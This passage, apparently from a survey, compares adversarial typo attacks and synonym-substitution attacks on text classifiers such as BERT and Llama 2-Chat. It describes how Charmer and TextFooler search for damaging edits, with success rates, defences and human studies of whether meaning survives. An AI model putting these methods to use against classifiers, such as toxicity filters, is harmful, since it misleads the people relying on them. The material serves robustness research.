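*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses a harder test, in which the attacker can put one typo in every word but must keep the first and last letters in place. The four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" then has more than 431 million variants. BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector, using the "a" fallback, averaged 35.3% accuracy across six language tasks against a search that tried only a tiny fraction of the variants. BERT alone averaged 6.6%.

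Their own defence sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters and gives every word in a cluster the same code. Words that can turn into the same typo tend to go together. For example, "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. If both words have the same code, the defence doesn't need to work out which one the writer meant. Larger clusters make the system harder to attack but lose more distinctions between words, so the method balances the two.

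Each sentence has few possible encodings, so Jones and colleagues could check all of them. For 66% of the film reviews, every permitted combination of typos produced the same encoding, so no permitted attack could change the outcome. Average accuracy against the worst permitted typos was 71.3%. The encoding method lowered accuracy on clean text to 76.1%, from 86.2% for ordinary BERT.

The method works by discarding information about which word was there, so this result is not evidence that the original words were recoverable, as a corrector's success would be. The result does show how much ambiguity a typo can create when a word is read without its context.

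### Attacks outside the limits

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) reply that both defences depend on limits placed on the attacker. Under these limits, the attacker may not edit the same word twice, change a word's first or last character, edit words of fewer than four characters, or use anything except lowercase English letters. Real attackers have no reason to obey these rules. In particular, they can put a space in the middle of a word.

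The Charmer attack needs the model's output scores but not its gradients. It first tries a blank at every position in the text, including the gaps between characters, and records how much each one raises the loss. At the 20 positions where a blank raises the loss most, it then tries deletion and every character in the dataset. It keeps the most damaging edit and repeats the process until the classifier makes a mistake or the attack reaches its edit limit, normally ten.

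Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer on BERT with film reviews, first with all five limits and then with one removed at a time. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Limit removed | Against Pruthi and colleagues' word recognition | Against Jones and colleagues' clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No words under four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
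| Last character fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The cluster defence's results fit their argument almost perfectly. It stops nearly every attack that stays within the limits, but fails once the attacker can use a space or a punctuation mark. The word recognition model, by contrast, failed even with all the limits in place. In Pruthi and colleagues' own test, one edit overturned only about 15% of the correct classifications that BERT made with the "a" fallback. Charmer could make more edits and use any letter, not just those on neighbouring keys.

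HotFlip follows only one of the five limits, one change per word, and that limit made little difference here. So neither defence is a good one against HotFlip's typical flips, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test either against HotFlip.

The failures also show that a corrector's mistakes are weak evidence about human readers. In a review praising a film's acting and music, Charmer flipped one internal character, changing "astounding" to "antounding", and the word recognition model "corrected" it to "annoying". Almost any reader would see the right word. The model also turned "ch rming" into "cold running", although the misspelled text had kept its meaning.

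### Can a sentence spare a word?

The five limits were meant to keep each word recognizable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary for classifying sentences, since an attack may destroy one word's meaning if it preserves the sentence's meaning. That is reasonable for a long review with several words of praise. Even if "ch rming" were unreadable, "a ch rming and often affecting journey" would still be positive.

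But some sentences, like many toxic comments, depend on a single word. One of Charmer's published examples changes "not" to "Got" in a statement that articles on a website "are not able to be searched". A reader may guess from the odd capital that the word was "not", but anyone who doesn't will take the sentence to mean the opposite. The task was to judge whether this statement followed from another, so losing the negation would probably change the correct answer as well as the meaning.

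In a news item about a grant for a chemistry company, Charmer adds one letter to the credit "AP", making it "AFP". These are two different news agencies, so "AFP" doesn't look like a typo. The item's topic stays the same, but it now credits the wrong source.

The limits that Abad Rocamora and colleagues call unrealistic would have blocked both edits, because "not" and "AP" have fewer than four letters. HotFlip's vocabulary rule would probably have blocked them too. Such rules make an attack easier to defend against, but they also remove some of the edits most likely to mislead people. An attacker who ignores the rules will succeed more often, but in more of those successes the edit may have changed the text's correct label.

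It is unclear how many of Charmer's examples have this problem. In their main experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured closeness to the original by edit distance and sentence-encoder similarity, not by asking people. Testing their premise requires human ratings because it is about what readers still understand.

### Beyond BERT

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. They instructed it to classify a sentence and used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers to guide the attack. They used a faster version of Charmer that examines only one position per step. On film reviews, it succeeded 95.47% of the time, with 2.55 edits on average. Against BERT, which is smaller still, it succeeded every time with 1.74 edits. DeepWordBug, the older misspelling attack, fooled Llama 2 on only 50.82% of the reviews and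 needed about twice as many edits.

They think adversarial training is a more promising defence than spelling correction. When they trained BERT on Charmer's single-character edits, the success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, while accuracy on clean reviews dropped from 92.43% to 87.20%. The gain in robustness was much larger than the one Pruthi and colleagues got from adversarial training, although the two teams used different training methods and attacks.

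Llama 2 is several generations behind the models of 2025 and 2026, so we can't assume its failure rates apply to them. These rates also don't measure how often a model misreads ordinary typos, because Charmer searches for the few edits that do the most damage.

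## Character flips compared with synonym substitution

Instead of misspelling a word, an attacker can replace it with a synonym. This leaves no typos, but it preserves meaning only if the new word is a synonym in that sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried both character flips and word substitutions, and were much less confident that the word substitutions preserved meaning. They point out that if an attack changes "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake.

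### HotFlip for whole words

The word-level version of HotFlip uses the same gradient estimate, but each one-hot vector stands for a word instead of a character. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it against a network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. To protect the meaning, they allowed a replacement only under these conditions:

- The network's vectors for the two words have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions would score 1).
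- Both words are the same part of speech.
- The original is not a stopword, and the replacement is not another form of the same word.

With one or two replacements per sentence, HotFlip's word-substitution attack produced 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier labelled correctly. The character version succeeded on more than 90% of news texts. The two attacks were tested on different classifiers and datasets, and the character version could make many more edits, so the gap reflects more than the difficulty of preserving meaning. Still, it suggests that few word changes both pass a strict check and fool the model.

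Even some of the published examples shift the meaning while preserving the sentiment. In one negative review, "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse" becomes "a terrific name", which is stronger praise. In another, an actor "exudes none of the charm or charisma" that might hold an audience, and replacing "exudes" with "infuses" produces a sentence that barely makes sense.

### How TextFooler replaces words

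Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a synonym attack that needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. It first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word *w* from the text *X* in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label *Y* falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If a classifier scores a review 0.95 for "positive", and 0.60 after "riveting" is deleted, TextFooler gives "riveting" an importance of 0.35. When a deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score.

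TextFooler then works through the words from the most important down, skipping stopwords. For each one, it proceeds as follows:

1. It proposes up to 50 of the nearest words, using vectors designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards those that bring the sentence-encoder similarity below a threshold.
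4. If any surviving candidate changes the model's label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

In one successful example, characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" are instead "cast in impossibly engineered circumstances", and "totally estranged from reality" becomes "fully estranged from reality". The meaning is nearly the same, though "engineered" is a less obvious criticism than "contrived".

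The sentence check removes some bad candidates. Without it, TextFooler turned "a south of the border melrose place" into "melrose mise". With it, TextFooler produced "melrose spot", which is better English but still loses the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*, because a synonym for "place" doesn't work when the word is part of a name.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words. On AG's News, the collection used to test HotFlip, it cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% by replacing 22% of the words. HotFlip's typical news example has a typo in about every fourth word, so the two attacks change a similar share of the words.

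### How well the replacements preserve meaning

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered items from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. People gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI items.

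The researchers also describe where their attack fails. It can pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" becomes "One man testify the ransom money to the other". A close replacement can also matter more in one task than in another. For example, if "kid" is replaced with "girl" in "A kid is running", the sentence no longer follows from "a kid with red hat is running".

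Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, because they distrust questions about how "similar" two texts are. Of two synonym attacks, TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5, close to the "not sure" midpoint, and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. Both were below the researchers' threshold of 4. In one TextFooler example, a film that delivers "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" becomes one that delivers "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably change theirs too. This counts as a successful attack, although the new label is arguably correct.

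Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. They also asked whether the altered text preserved the original's meaning, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). TextFooler averaged 2.47, and only two of the other attacks scored higher. The last column of the table shows each study's result converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

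| Study | Question about TextFooler's texts | Average | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, film reviews | Is the altered sentence similar? | 0.91 of 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.28 of 5 | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Does the altered text preserve the meaning? | 2.47 of 4 | 0.49 |

The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The studies also used different texts and target models, and Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with as many as 40% of the words changed.

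TextFooler did far better in their test of labels. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 85.9% of its texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the researchers had asked only about the label, as HotFlip's human study did, TextFooler would have seemed nearly harmless. An attack can therefore preserve labels well but meaning poorly, which is a good reason not to infer from HotFlip's label results that its flips preserve meaning.

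### Success rates under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. These are the results against BERT on film-review sentences:

| Measure | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.18 |
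| Accuracy of people telling altered from real text (chance is 50%) | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| Attack success rate | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing only this limit raised the success rate on film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing only the sentence limit raised it to 28.7% and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

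A strict threshold also rejects harmless replacements, so the fall doesn't show that nearly nine in ten of TextFooler's successes had changed the meaning. But it fits what Ebrahimi and colleagues found with their 41 examples. Most of word replacement's success seems to depend on loose standards for what counts as a synonym.

Nobody has applied the same procedure to HotFlip's character flips. If researchers discarded every flip that readers could not correct, HotFlip's success rate would fall too, but there is no good estimate of how much.

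Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary film reviews, while adding examples made under the stricter limits slightly raised it. Training on HotFlip's character flips made a news classifier more accurate on clean text. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with TextFooler's replacements changing the correct label more often.

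### The human comparison that used HotFlip's word flips

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) had people rate both HotFlip and TextFooler, which at first looks like the comparison we need. They also list HotFlip among studies that largely ignored whether adversarial examples read naturally and keep their label. The criticism about naturalness is fair, but HotFlip's human study did test whether examples kept their label.

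For each attack, the raters judged 50 altered Yelp reviews of at most 50 words. Both attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%. Raters called 74% of TextFooler's texts good paraphrases of the originals. The table shows the other main results.

| Text | Bad paraphrase | Reads naturally | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | – | 72% | 86% | 6% |
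| TextFooler | 19% | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| HotFlip, word flips | 81% | 48% | 57% | 27% |

These are poor results for HotFlip, but Xu and colleagues tested only its word flips, as they explain in a footnote. They left out character flips because these would have amounted to deleting words. Their classifiers look up each word in a fixed list and treat every string outside it as the same unknown word. "mooP" and "moox" are therefore identical to the classifiers, and choosing one letter over the other makes no difference to an attack.

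The word flips probably also lacked the limits that Ebrahimi and colleagues considered necessary, since Xu and colleagues describe filters for similarity and part of speech only for TextFooler. On sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, one HotFlip word flip per sentence cut a classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%, overturning about 60% of its correct answers. Ebrahimi and colleagues, using sentences from the same website, had overturned 2% with up to two flips. The classifiers were different, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

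The ratings therefore compare a synonym attack that filters its candidates with a word attack that apparently does not. They support Ebrahimi and colleagues' warning about unconstrained word changes, but they do not measure whether readers can understand "mooP".

Dyrmishi and colleagues don't compare character flips with synonym substitution. They left out HotFlip, which they class as a word-based attack, because it was incompatible with recent BERT-based models. They also left out character attacks because people spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. But the fact that typos are easy to notice and correct doesn't imply that they destroy meaning.

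### People judging both kinds of edit

A few studies have shown participants both character edits and word edits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) made random edits instead of searching for damaging ones. Their 20 participants saw each altered text beside its original.

The first set contained typos, changes of letter case and three mild word edits, such as repeating a word or changing a verb's tense. Each text had one to three edits, and participants judged 94% of the texts to be understandable and to have kept the same meaning. The second set contained synonym replacements, deleted words, added or removed negations, and scrambled word order. Participants judged only 39% of these texts to be meaningful and consistent with the original label.

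The researchers asked a different question about each set, and negation is supposed to change the meaning, so the gap between 94% and 39% is not a comparison of typos with synonyms. The 94% is still direct evidence that a few random typos rarely destroy meaning. But HotFlip makes more changes and aims them at the places that matter most to the classifier, which may also be the words that matter most to a reader.

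*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tests an attack that mixes both kinds of edit. The attack can insert a space into a word, delete or swap letters, replace a letter with a similar-looking one, or replace the whole word with a near neighbour. The researchers showed 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, drawn from film reviews and online comments, to 297 crowd workers. The workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. But the researchers did not separate these figures by type of edit, and they asked the workers only about the label.

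The closest to a direct comparison is Chen and colleagues' study of disinformation and toxic text, in which raters found that DeepWordBug's misspellings kept more of the attacker's meaning than TextFooler's replacements did. However, DeepWordBug differs from HotFlip because it picks an important word and makes a random typo in it. No known study has used human raters to compare how well HotFlip's character flips and TextFooler's substitutions preserve meaning.

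### Why similarity scores do not settle the question

Automatic scores exist for both kinds of attack, but they conflict. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report the average sentence-encoder similarity between original and altered texts for several attacks on BERT. Their table covers news items, film reviews (SST-2) and RTE, which also tests whether one statement follows from another.

| Attack | Kind of edit | AG's News | SST-2 | RTE |
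|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| TextFooler | Words | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | Characters | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Charmer | Characters | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On news and film reviews, TextFooler scores above one older character attack and below the other. On RTE, it scores above all three character attacks. Either kind of edit can therefore appear to preserve meaning better, depending on which dataset and attacks are compared.

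The scores also favour TextFooler because Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same model that TextFooler uses to filter its candidates. TextFooler discards replacements that this encoder rates as too different, so the remaining ones will score well even where the encoder is wrong about how readers would understand them.

Misspellings may have the opposite problem, because an encoder can fail to recognize a misspelled word for much the same reason that the classifier does. A low score then reflects the encoder's difficulty, not a reader's. A different measure also slightly favors word attacks. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, word attacks score above 0.98 and character attacks above 0.97. However, the word attacks changed roughly 7% to 14% of the text, while the character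 attacks changed less than 1%.

Encoder scores can still be informative for comparing edits of the same kind. In Xu and colleagues' tests on short Yelp reviews, TextFooler had an encoder score of 84 out of 100 and HotFlip's word flips had 38, which agrees with the human ratings. HotFlip still scored 80 on BLEU, which measures word overlap, although raters called most of its texts bad paraphrases. But agreement with human ratings on word replacements does not show that an encoder can accurately compare how much a typo and a wrong synonym change meaning.

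### Noticing a change and undoing it

People often notice when an attack replaces words with synonyms. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of unaltered ones. Even when they knew how many words the attack had changed, they found only 54.7% of them.

In the *TextBugger* study, workers marked only 30.1% of the edits as suspicious. They spotted inserted spaces most easily, then replaced letters, and replaced words least of all. Almost all the replaced letters they caught were an "o" turned into a zero. HotFlip does not favor similar-looking characters, so its flips are probably easier to see. The replaced words contain no spelling mistakes, and a commercial spelling checker corrected fewer than 10% of them.

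Readers who notice a change are also less able to recover the original when the attack has replaced a whole word. "MooP" keeps three of the four letters of "mood", and a reader can infer the last from the surrounding phrase. The spelling of "baffling" doesn't point to "riveting", so a reader who suspects a substitution can only guess at the original from the rest of the review. If "girl" replaces "kid", the sentence is ordinary and gives no reason for suspicion. A character flip can fail in this way too, as "Kiel" for "Kiew" shows, but only when it happens to produce another plausible word. Synonym substitution always produces a real word, so readers can never detect its mistakes from spelling.
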